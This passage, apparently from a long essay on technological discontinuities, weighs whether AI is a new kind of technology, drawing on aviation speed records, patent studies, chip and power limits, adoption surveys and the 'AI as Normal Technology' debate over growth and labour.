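Some famous inventions caused no robust jump in the measures that AI Impacts examined. Penicillin did not cause one in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug already worked, though it was much more unpleasant to take. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning, was not ten years ahead of the contest's trend, but the test was weak because that trend was only two years old. The ratings of chess programs rose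 so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

The method also deliberately excludes one kind of novelty. When a technology does something for the first time, the relevant measure goes from zero to a positive number, which would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside because every invention has one. The first scooter factory, for instance, raised the number of its scooters from zero to one. The paper argues that a first step that mattered would also cause a jump in some broader measure that people already tracked, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is plausible for inventions that are valuable from the start, but many new classes of technology begin with crude versions that are worth too little to cause such a jump.

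### A new kind of machine at an ordinary speed

The aeroplane was a clear break with the ships and trains that carried passengers before it. It stayed up by moving wings through the air, it needed a light engine, and its early builders included bicycle makers. Yet the Wright brothers' first aeroplane reached only about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a few weeks after an electric railcar near Berlin had reached 130.

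Aircraft speed records then rose without any dramatic leap. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and finds only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In 1956 a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, put the record 19 years ahead of trend. The rate of improvement changed much more, from an average of 16 miles an hour per year before that flight to 129 per year over the next nine years. Because these records include only aircraft, they can't show whether the appearance of the aeroplane itself caused a jump in speed. To test that, we need a measure that compares aeroplanes with the older machines they competed against.

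The Atlantic crossing is one example. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years, and the record in 1909 was about 30 miles an hour, the same speed as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Grace calculates that if that aeroplane had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but it had nowhere near the range. By 1919, when aeroplanes could fly that far, they had also become much faster. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours at an average of about 122 miles an hour, roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

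The aeroplane, a new class of machine, arrived in 1903, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic did not jump until 1919, when gradual gains in range had made the flight possible. Someone who plotted the speed and range of aircraft could have anticipated this jump, but the Atlantic records alone showed no sign of it until the aeroplane beat every ship by a wide margin.

Jet-powered cars changed how quickly the land speed record rose. Cars with driven wheels held the record until 1963, when jets took over. According to AI Impacts, the change caused no jump of more than ten years' progress, measured against a straight line through all the records. But the record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, and it then began to rise by 164. Grace noticed that abrupt changes in the rate of progress often accompany jumps, as they did in 14 of the 15 trends that had such a change.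 She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern as the aeroplane in 1957. Such a missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it is moving at about 7,000 knots when its engines stop. The first missile with enough range therefore had to be far faster than any aeroplane, even though rockets had been improving gradually. Grace points out that an observer who knew this could have predicted the jump from the rising speed of shorter-range rockets.

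## Artificial intelligence so far

AI is undisputedly a nested technology, since it needs chips, electricity and text from the web, but people disagree about whether the knowledge and companies behind it still belong to computing, and about how much it has already changed the rest of the economy.

### What a language model runs on

Early AI programs followed rules that people wrote for them. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, diagnosed infections by applying rules from specialists. Most current systems are neural networks, which contain a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, software has it predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) describes the shift from rule-based programs to neural networks as a change in where knowledge is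 stored, from explicit rules to parameters that nobody wrote.

Nobody knows how to write a procedure for recognising a face or composing a short story in the style of Edgar Allan Poe, but training can produce one from examples. This is a good reason to think AI passes the function test, although a sceptic could reply that a trained model is just another program for a universal machine. AI fails the phenomenon test because it uses only natural effects that its chips already used.

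Most language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. It divides a text into small pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and compares every piece with all the others to work out which ones affect its meaning. A text of 1,000 pieces requires about a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 requires about 4 million. The comparisons don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can do thousands of them at once.

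These processors have become much cheaper for the work they do. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares a $349 processor from 2007 that could do 0.3 trillion operations a second with a $299 one from 2024 that could do 15.1 trillion. The price of a trillion operations a second fell from $1,163 to $20, or about 21% a year. Better methods also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months up to 2024.

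Total spending has risen anyway, because developers train larger models and far more people use them. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to invest 77% more in 2026 than the year before. These figures cover all their capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses as well as data centres.

Data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and the forecasts that Baily and colleagues cite for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. In September 2026, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation. Its power capacity of about 946 megawatts is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

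### Which layer limits growth?

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electricity networks, borrowed the military term "reverse salient" for a part of a system that has fallen behind the rest. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) apply the term to AI in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* They divide AI into algorithms, computing power and data, and note that whichever part performs worst relative to the others holds them back.

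Chips are the most obvious candidate. In April 2026 Moggi described a limited supply of the most advanced AI chips and long waits for delivery. Only a few companies can design or make these chips. A developer also can't replace one large cluster with many small ones, because training depends on fast connections between the chips.

Electricity is becoming a tighter limit because, since about 2003, faster chips have needed more power and more cooling. Before then, each generation of chips had parts 30% shorter and narrower than the last, so they took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The power needed for a given area of chip stayed roughly the same, even though it did more work. Baily and colleagues were not very worried about this in 2025, because the best industrial supercomputers had roughly doubled their energy efficiency since 2022 and forecasters expected American power generation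 to grow. But electricity use will still rise if companies add computing capacity faster than efficiency improves.

Training data is a limit that is easier to get around. A second copy of a text adds no new information, and models learn less from social media posts than from scientific articles, so the scarce resource is new information. Developers can buy private data or have models generate practice material. They have also improved results by letting models work longer on each answer, which makes progress depend more on chips and electricity.

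Computing capacity, meaning advanced chips and powered buildings to run them in, therefore looks like the tightest physical limit in 2026. Neither Moggi nor Baily and colleagues measure how much each shortage reduces growth, so this ranking is a judgement, and whether chips or power is scarcer may differ between regions. The limit also qualifies Sharma's point that AI spreads quickly because its lower layers already exist. They do, but the companies building AI now have to enlarge them, and power stations take longer to build than apps.

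### A patent test of the computing paradigm

Perez's view that AI continues the computing revolution is partly a claim about who develops it. Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?*, using Dosi's idea of a technological paradigm. They reasoned that when a new paradigm emerges, the technology spreads beyond the industry it came from, young firms overtake established ones, and other inventions follow. If AI were just the next step in computing, the established computing companies should have kept their lead.

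Researchers searched the titles and abstracts of patents worldwide for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network", counting multiple filings for the same invention once. They found 101,594 AI inventions from 23,915 applicants between 2000 and 2016. The yearly number rose from 2,372 to 14,205. The same applicants also patented almost 6.5 million other inventions, but the yearly number of those rose by only 17%.

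| Measure | Start of period | End of period | Same applicants' other patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patents from core computing and communications industries | About 50% | About 35% | Similar but smaller changes |
| Share from the 50 largest applicants each year | About 50% | Below 30% | From about 50% to about 35% |
| Correlation between one year's ranking and the next | About 0.3 | Below 0.1 | About 0.85 throughout |
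| Share of applicants with their first AI patent | Just over 55% (2006) | Almost 70% | |
| Average age of applicants at first AI patent | 19 years (2006) | 12 years | |
| Share from applicants founded in 2000 or later | Under 6% | 55% | 25% at the end |

The fall in the core industries' share came entirely from manufacturers of electronic and electrical equipment. Software and telecommunications companies held steady at about 11% of AI patents. The share from service industries outside computing, such as education, research and retail, rose from about 12% to 36%.

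The ranking measure is Spearman's correlation, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of applicants and *d* is the number of places each one moves from one year to the next. If the top two of five applicants swap places and so do the bottom two, four applicants each move one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. When the correlation is near zero, last year's ranking is almost useless for predicting this year's.

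Damioli and colleagues studied 10,624 applicants that filed their first AI patent between 2003 and 2013 to see whether AI prompts other inventions. On average, these applicants patented 24.4 other inventions in the three years before their first AI patent and 43.6 in the three years after, a rise of 78.7%. Over three years, other patenting in the whole sample typically rose by 5.9%. About 80% of the extra inventions came from the 10% of applicants that had already been patenting the most, which suggests that AI mainly helps applicants with a large research operation to apply it to.

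But Damioli and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group. A company that is expanding its research will probably file more patents of every kind, so its first AI patent may be a result of the expansion rather than its cause.

Some of the other measures probably exaggerate the break as well. The 50 largest applicants' share of other patents also fell a good deal, so much of the decline in their share of AI patents wasn't specific to AI. The average applicant filed fewer than three AI inventions a year, and at that level one extra patent can move a company past hundreds of others, so the ranking would be unstable even if nothing important had changed. This objection is weaker for the 50 largest applicants, whose AI ranking was also less stable than their ranking in other patents and became even less stable. Any fast-growing field also attracts many first-time applicants. And the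 study dates some companies from their latest consolidation, so an old company that had reorganised could look young.

American applicants are under-represented in the sample, with 11% of the AI inventions compared with 37% for Chinese applicants, although the best-known American companies are included. The search terms cover robots, drones, virtual reality and the "internet of things", so many of these inventions have little to do with neural networks. The data end in 2016, a year before the transformer was introduced and six years before ChatGPT was released.

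The shift between industries is the most convincing result, because the field could have grown without spreading beyond computing. But the study mostly records where engineers work, rather than the knowledge that Dosi's paradigm is mainly about. A bank that patents a fraud detector may rely on the same knowledge as a software company.

### Signs of continuity

Research on the knowledge behind these technologies tends to support Perez. Damioli and colleagues cite two patent studies as evidence of continuity. Lee and Lee (2021) compared recent digital technologies with earlier ones in American patents, and Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli (2023) mapped the knowledge behind automation. Marco Vivarelli is also one of Damioli's co-authors, so he has produced evidence for both sides.

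Igna and Venturini (2023), cited by Damioli and colleagues, studied innovative European companies from 1995 to 2016 and found that a company was more likely to patent in AI if it had already patented in computing and communications. This fits Perez's claim that skills carry over from one digital technology to the next. But the study also found that the factors driving innovation in AI and in the older field were becoming less alike. Prior experience is also weaker evidence of continuity between technologies than it looks, because a company can move from an old technology into a new class of technology, as IBM did when it went from punched cards to computers.

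Moggi argues for continuity on different grounds. He treats semiconductors as the underlying paradigm, and the internet, digital platforms and AI as successive "regimes" within it, each with its own way of creating value. He says that AI can advance only as fast as chips allow, and that language models extend earlier neural networks without introducing a fundamentally new way of learning.

The first of these reasons is not enough, because the computer also depends on electricity. The second is better, but it covers only the latest step. Moggi describes the earlier move from written rules to learning from data as a change of paradigm. He uses "paradigm" both for how engineers solve problems and for how the whole economy is organised, and AI can be new in the first sense but not the second. The first sense matters more for the paradigm test, which is about knowledge and professions. In that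 sense the change from rules to learning is a real break, even if most of the people who made it were computer scientists.

### Do a few frontier developers reverse the finding?

In the patent data, AI was becoming less concentrated, but a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have since come to dominate the development of the most capable models. Moggi thinks the technology makes this likely. Models improve fairly predictably when developers increase computing power, data and parameters together, so a company with more money can train a better model, which brings in more users and revenue to pay for the next one. Training also has a very high fixed cost, while each additional user costs little, which favours large suppliers.

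He distinguishes the developers of these models from the much larger number of companies that build products with them. The first group is small and hard to join, but the second is still fairly easy to join. A start-up can rent access to a model and sell a tool for lawyers without training one, though it depends on its supplier's prices and rules.

Moggi's argument about scale weakens the patent study's picture of AI as a field open to small newcomers, but it doesn't quite reverse the finding. He is writing about the largest models, while the patents cover everything from drones to face recognition, and he doesn't offer a new count of patents. The theory that Damioli and colleagues use also predicts concentration later on, with large established firms usually taking over once a new paradigm settles down. The United States had hundreds of carmakers early in the twentieth century and three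 dominant ones a few decades later, but the car is still considered a new technology and not a continuation of the carriage.

Which firms lead the industry matters more. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, which fits the idea of young firms overtaking old ones. But both rely on chips and data centres from established companies, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon remain among the strongest competitors. According to Moggi, AI has changed the ranking of the big technology companies without displacing them. The makers of vacuum tubes fared much worse when the transistor arrived. So far, AI's result on the paradigm test is mixed. There are new methods and some new firms, but much of the old industry is still in place.

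### One technology or a large system?

Vannuccini and Prytkova propose that AI is a large technical system, a term from the history of technology for networks such as railways, telephones and electricity supply, which combine equipment, organisations and rules. They think it is too early to give AI its usual label, general-purpose technology, and that the label may never fit, because it was meant for a single technology that many industries use as a component.

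Their main objection was that few businesses used AI much, even though it had many uses. In a census survey of American firms for 2017, only 2.8% were using or testing machine learning. Most of the large-scale use was in online retail and advertising, at a few very large companies. They also argued that AI has substitutes. If it disappeared, firms could go back to older software or to people, whereas a factory could hardly manage without electricity.

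The first objection is much weaker now because its figures predate ChatGPT. The second relies on a standard that Cave and colleagues rejected because electricity would also fail it. Substitutes often look adequate until firms have reorganised around the new technology.

Their account of how AI improves has held up better. In the standard theory, one industry improves the core technology and many others benefit. Vannuccini and Prytkova see improvements passing between industries in many directions, because each user needs something different from algorithms, chips and data. A driverless car needs accurate software and chips that don't drain the battery. A drug company wants algorithms whose reasoning it can inspect, and access to medical records, which privacy law may restrict. An advance in one part can be of little use until another part improves too.

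Vannuccini and Prytkova therefore expect the main delays with AI to be on the supply side, where producers have to obtain data, chips and skilled staff before they have a product to sell. With the electric motor, the delay came from users, who took decades to rebuild their factories. The current shortage of computing capacity supports their view. But a hospital that can already buy a good diagnostic tool and doesn't use it is an example of delay by users, so both kinds can occur together.

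Vannuccini and Prytkova also borrow Hughes's idea of momentum. A large system eventually becomes hard to redirect because so many companies, habits and investments depend on its present form. In the 2024 journal version of *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?*, they warn that the young AI industry is already "rapidly ossifying".

The labels "large technical system" and "general-purpose technology" can overlap, and electricity supply is a standard example of both. Treating AI as a system is useful because it focuses forecasters on the slowest part, but it does not establish how much AI will add to growth.

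### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Baily and colleagues address the size of the effect more directly. They look only at generative AI, which produces material such as text, images and computer code, and ask which of three older inventions it most resembles.

The light bulb made work easier and safer, but its direct effect on growth ended once every workplace had one. If better lighting raised output per hour by 3% as it spread over thirty years, it would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth during that period and nothing afterwards. The dynamo was a general-purpose technology because it kept improving and led factories to reorganise, which produced new gains as earlier ones ran out. The microscope was a method of invention because it made research more productive, and so contributed to discoveries that its makers could not have foreseen.

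"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" concludes that generative AI has features of both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool for making discoveries, like the microscope. The evidence that it is a general-purpose technology is stronger. It is clearly improving, and it has led to other products, including programs that write and test software, controls for robots, and tools that turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into clinical notes. Studies of particular tasks have found large gains. Call-centre staff became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and in one experiment programmers finished a task almost 56% faster.

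However, radiologists who received AI predictions often gained little from them, because they found it hard to judge how much to trust the software. Gains at companies that were not digital from the start also depend on co-invention, and Baily and colleagues leave open how quickly it will happen.

AI could help researchers in four ways. It can improve observation, for example by filling in the missing parts of a blurred telescope image. It can find patterns in large collections of text. It can help organise research, since a detailed computer model of a machine or a patient may replace some physical trials. And it can draft papers and grant applications, though checking the drafts may use up the time saved. Using AI to improve observation carries a particular risk, because a model fills gaps with whatever its training data make most likely and may therefore hide the unlikely findings that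 lead to many discoveries.

Their indicators of AI's use in research are also indirect. American AI patents rose by about 50% soon after 2018 and stayed at that level, but these are patents on AI, and most provide little evidence of whether AI helped anyone invent something else. About 60 listed companies a quarter now mention AI together with research in calls with investors, which is better evidence of interest than of results. Scientists use chatbots a lot relative to how many scientists there are, but this doesn't show that they are making more discoveries. Researchers disagree about whether these models learn the underlying structure of what they describe or only a large collection of rules of thumb. If they learn only rules of thumb, the models may be poor at finding new scientific laws.

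The conclusion became slightly more cautious between versions. The 2025 paper claimed "substantial evidence" that generative AI belongs in both categories. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) call the evidence "suggestive" but still expect a noteworthy rise in productivity.

They add that earlier digital technologies, including older kinds of machine learning, may be contributing less to growth than they did. Generative AI might then only keep growth from slowing, as new technologies do in Carlaw and Lipsey's model. A technology could therefore be both a dynamo and a microscope and still fail the growth test.

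### How many people use AI, and how much?

Estimates of AI use vary widely, mostly because surveys ask different people different questions. Baily and colleagues bring together figures from the US Census Bureau, the consulting firm McKinsey, and the pollsters Gallup and Pew.

| Survey | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, American firms | March 2026 | About 17% use AI |
| McKinsey, mainly large companies | November 2025 | 88% use AI |
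| Gallup, American workers | Late 2025 | 50% have used AI at work, 13% use it daily |
| Pew, American workers | September 2025 | 21% use AI for at least some of their work |

The Census figure has probably risen since. Two August 2026 publications, the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, together show a rise from 18% to 22% over eight months on the same Census question.

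The gap between 17% and 88% is smaller than it looks. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms, nearly all of them small, while most of McKinsey's respondents work at large corporations. An economy might have 98 firms with ten workers each and two with 490 each. If both large firms and 15 of the small ones used AI, only 17% of firms would use it, but those firms would employ 58% of workers. The share of firms that use AI can be much lower than the share of people who work at one.

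Counting the firms that use AI can also overstate how much work it does, because a firm counts as a user even if one employee occasionally asks a chatbot to improve an e-mail. The Gallup figures better distinguish how many workers use AI from how often they use it. Half of American workers had used AI at work, but only about a quarter of those used it every day. Use also varies widely between jobs. Anthropic's analysis of conversations with its model Claude found unusually heavy use in a group of occupations, led by programming, that make up only about an eighth of American employment. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information industry mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across all industries.

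Large companies are starting to use AI for longer tasks. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Paul David's account of the electric motor would lead us to expect such a gap while firms reorganise. The same gap would appear if AI were of little value to most of them, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations using surveys of use.

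## AI that could do most human work

Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took over certain kinds of work, and people moved to the work that remained. Every general-purpose technology on record has followed this pattern. Some researchers and AI developers now expect systems that could do most paid work, including the research that produces new technology. If they are right, a forecaster who relies on past cases would be extrapolating to a situation unlike any of them.

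### Three levels of transformation

People use "transformative" to describe very different effects of AI. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) distinguish three levels of change, which differ in how many parts of life the change reaches and how extreme it is. Change at any level is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources.

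| Level | Effect | Historical comparison | Possible route for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Permanent change mainly in one field, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Permanent change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people control in ordinary language, or software that automates whole decisions |
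| Radically transformative | Change large enough to shift measures of human progress, such as income and health | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically useful tasks, or automate much of science |

The top level is what most forecasters mean by transformative AI. Many separate services could together do most human work, so this level doesn't require a single machine with a humanlike mind.

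Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat a widespread rise in productivity as a key sign of the middle level. This sign is less dependable than it sounds, because Ristuccia and Solomou found no general productivity bonus from electricity, one of the examples of that level.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no single technology has reached the top level before. Steam power is the obvious candidate, but historians disagree about whether it caused the Industrial Revolution, and Crafts's estimates of its effect in the early decades are small. Both revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies combined with social changes. They suggest that AI may be an exception because it is a method that leads to many technologies, including language software, computer vision and robots that learn. That is a weak reason by itself, because electricity also led to many technologies,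 including motors, lamps and telephones, and they put it at the middle level.

### A ladder of generality

The best-known case for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people remain in control of it, and they regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

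Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality. At each rung, people need less effort to get a machine to do a new task.

| Rung | What someone must do to get a new task done |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | Build another machine |
| Programmable computer | Rewire or reset the same machine |
| Stored-program computer | Write a program |
| Machine learning | Collect examples and decide which features of them matter |
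| Deep learning | Collect examples and let the network find the features |
| Pretrained model | Adapt an existing model with relatively few examples |
| Instruction-tuned model | Describe the task in ordinary language |

Hollerith's census machine was near the bottom of this ladder, ENIAC was a rung higher, and von Neumann's design was the next rung. ChatGPT is at the top so far. On this view, the latest models are one more rung on a ladder that began before electronics, and nobody knows how many rungs remain. Experts have underestimated how many before. The organisers of the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months.

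The ladder is good evidence that AI developed gradually, but gradual steps can still end in something new. The range of aeroplanes also grew gradually, but once one could cross the Atlantic, the speed record for the crossing jumped. The ladder measures how much effort a person needs to put in. If a future system could work out for itself what needed doing and then do it, that effort would fall to almost nothing, and the machine would be doing the person's job. The two sides disagree about how many rungs away such a system is.

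### Speed limits between a model and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow change even if AI keeps improving. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from a new method to an economic effect into four stages, each with its own causes of delay.

| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
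| Products | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much users gain | Capable models are still unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Unreliability severely limits software agents because they carry out many steps in a row. In 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, considered an agent that books flights by calling a language model dozens of times. If each call fails 2% of the time and the agent needs 50 calls, it succeeds in only 0.98^50, or 36%, of its attempts. If the failure rate fell to 0.1%, the agent would succeed 95% of the time, so steady improvement in the model could turn a useless product into a good one fairly suddenly.

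AI agents seem able to do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan discussed Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916. They criticised Google for withholding the code and for calling a prompt of many thousands of lines a "single prompt". But they accepted that there is mounting evidence of agents working this way on certain tasks.

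The later stages depend more on people. Narayanan's talk cited a finding that 40% of American adults had tried generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that workers got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used it. Even if AI brought the same gain to every working hour, output would rise once, by 25%, which is large but far less than the growth in an industrial revolution.

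Some new abilities also reach the public long before most people use them. In a September 2025 guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, when a product becomes available, from diffusion, when people change what they do because of it. For nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. Surveys found that only 11% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12% in 2024.

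The ChatGPT example is weak evidence of slow adoption. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Users didn't have to retrain, so the barrier had been the inconvenience of choosing a model from a menu. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million users and about another year to reach 200 million, which they read as a sharp slowdown. But growth later picked up, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025.

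The guide gives a better reason to expect small gains. Offices and laboratories have already automated much of what was easy, so AI often speeds up work that isn't the bottleneck. In law, for example, better tools for one side may only lead the other side to use them too, without making justice better or cheaper.

Robin Hanson reaches a similar forecast with even less attention to the technology. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology), he argues that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have large effects because firms had to reorganise and build complementary equipment. Hanson was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and says he believed the hype of that boom. The economist Andrew McAfee thinks generative AI will spread faster because it comes over the internet and understands ordinary language, but Hanson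 replies that adding economic value takes much more than that. He advises people who fear a sudden change to watch economic growth and the share of people in work.

Those are sensible indicators, but they would confirm a change only after it had begun. Hanson's argument also assumes that AI belongs with steam and electricity, which is the point in dispute. He writes that nobody needs to follow the technical details to see the big picture, yet he expects AI to be transformative eventually. A forecaster would have to follow at least some of those details to know when the old pattern would stop applying.

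### Could AI be slow and still be different?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts much of what they say about speed. It concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it objects to their inferring that AI is continuous with past technology because its effects are gradual, and that it is normal because it is continuous. A transformation could take decades and still differ in kind from every earlier one. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts is also stronger evidence about how those institutions work than about AI.

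This objection is correct but limited. The steam engine took 80 to 100 years to make its largest contribution to British growth, but few historians would therefore call industrialisation continuous with farming. A long delay is a reason to predict that the effect will come later, but not that it will be smaller.

The guide on AI as Normal Technology had already answered a version of the criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are recommending that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also limit how far ahead they claim to see. They write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have usefully prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They do not know what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe, so their view is compatible with a radical change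 later in the century. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which decades matter.

The deeper disagreement is about what people will still contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human ability is not fixed by biology, because better tools, including AI, make people more capable. They say the fair comparison is between AI and people who use it. The 2026 reply objects that this counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in humans, and it cites chess as a warning. After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of a human and a computer, which for some years could beat a computer alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the human no longer added anything.

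Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual in how much a machine gains from sheer calculation. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 reply claims that evidence is already refuting both predictions. On forecasting, it cites research in which language models did better than the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and a projection that they would draw level by mid-2027. Drawing level would come close to refuting the prediction but would not refute it. On persuasion, the reply cites a study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than a human opponent in debates when it had personal information about that opponent. Changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own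 interests, so this study does not refute the prediction either.

Their older technical predictions have done worse. In 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan leaned towards the view that language models could do little beyond what was in their training data, and cited the models' poor results on puzzles designed to test new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original version of those puzzles. Their later argument about diffusion does not rely on that view, but its poor record is a reason to be careful with any argument that depends on what AI cannot do.

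Radiology shows why ability alone may not decide who keeps a job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters still expect the number of radiologists to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the expected growth to any skill at which radiologists beat AI. A critic could answer that AI has so far automated only part of the job.

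*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks where displaced workers would go next. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that needed brain power, but if machines replace brain power as well, no equally large category of work is left. Some work would remain because customers want a person to do it, as they may with a live performance or a carer. The 2026 reply doubts there would be enough of it, noting that television and film now take at least 20 times as much money as theatre.

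AI can also have large effects without first spreading through the economy. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs, citing average American growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in occupations that seemed vulnerable, but he disagrees with them about danger. In their May 2026 answer, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow organisational change, so they base their argument on society's ability to defend itself. AI could therefore affect economic growth like an ordinary general-purpose technology and still resemble nuclear weapons in the narrower field of security.

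### Workers that companies can build

An electric motor made a machinist more productive, but the factory still needed a machinist. An AI system with a suitable robot that could do the machinist's whole job would add a worker. Economists who take explosive growth seriously usually start from this difference.

Suppose labour receives 60% of an economy's income and capital, such as buildings and machines, receives 40%. In the standard model, doubling capital while the number of workers stays the same raises output by 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). Doubling both doubles output. Companies can build more machines when it is profitable, but they cannot build more workers, so each extra dollar of equipment adds less output than the last. If AI could replace labour completely, companies could build both, and the limited supply of workers would no longer reduce the return on further investment.

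Even then, growth might not be fast. Suppose an economy needs $3 of equipment, including AI workers, for each dollar of yearly output. It invests a quarter of its output in new equipment, and 5% of the old equipment wears out each year. Its equipment and output then both grow by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year, which is close to the recent growth of the world economy. If it needed only $1 of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, growth would be 20%. So replacing labour raises growth much more if the replacements are cheap to build and run.

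This possibility also complicates the comparison with factory electrification. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came when they rebuilt their factories. An AI system that took over an employee's duties would be a similar direct replacement, and a company could adopt it without much reorganising. But power for machinery was perhaps a twentieth of a factory's costs, while wages are more than half of national income in most rich countries. A direct replacement for labour could therefore be worth far more than a direct replacement for steam was. A commenter on Hanson's essay adds that AI might one day do some of the reorganising itself, but thinks that is a long way off.

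### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson also makes one of the boldest arguments for a new class. His paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) gives figures for the growth modes on which the growth test is based. It estimates that the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Farming thus multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and industry by about 140. If another transition brought a similar increase, the world economy would double in two weeks or less.

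This is consistent with his view that general-purpose technologies are slow. Steam, electricity and computing all belong to a single mode, and most new technologies do not start another. He expects that machines able to replace people could start one, but he does not think today's AI is close.

The forecast rests on only two transitions, and a third may be nothing like them or may never come. The forecast is also sensitive to the figures used. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Replacing Hanson's 6.3 years with 23 changes the predicted next doubling time from about two weeks to between five weeks and seven months, depending on which earlier transition the next one is assumed to resemble. The growth estimates for hunters and gatherers are also little more than guesses about population.

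Two cases still show that the growth rate can change by a very large factor. Steady growth since 1870 does not rule out a further change, because that whole period lies within one growth mode. The growth modes are a reason to keep an open mind about the upper limit, but they are not evidence about AI in particular, and they cannot be used to predict when a change would happen.

### When ideas get harder to find

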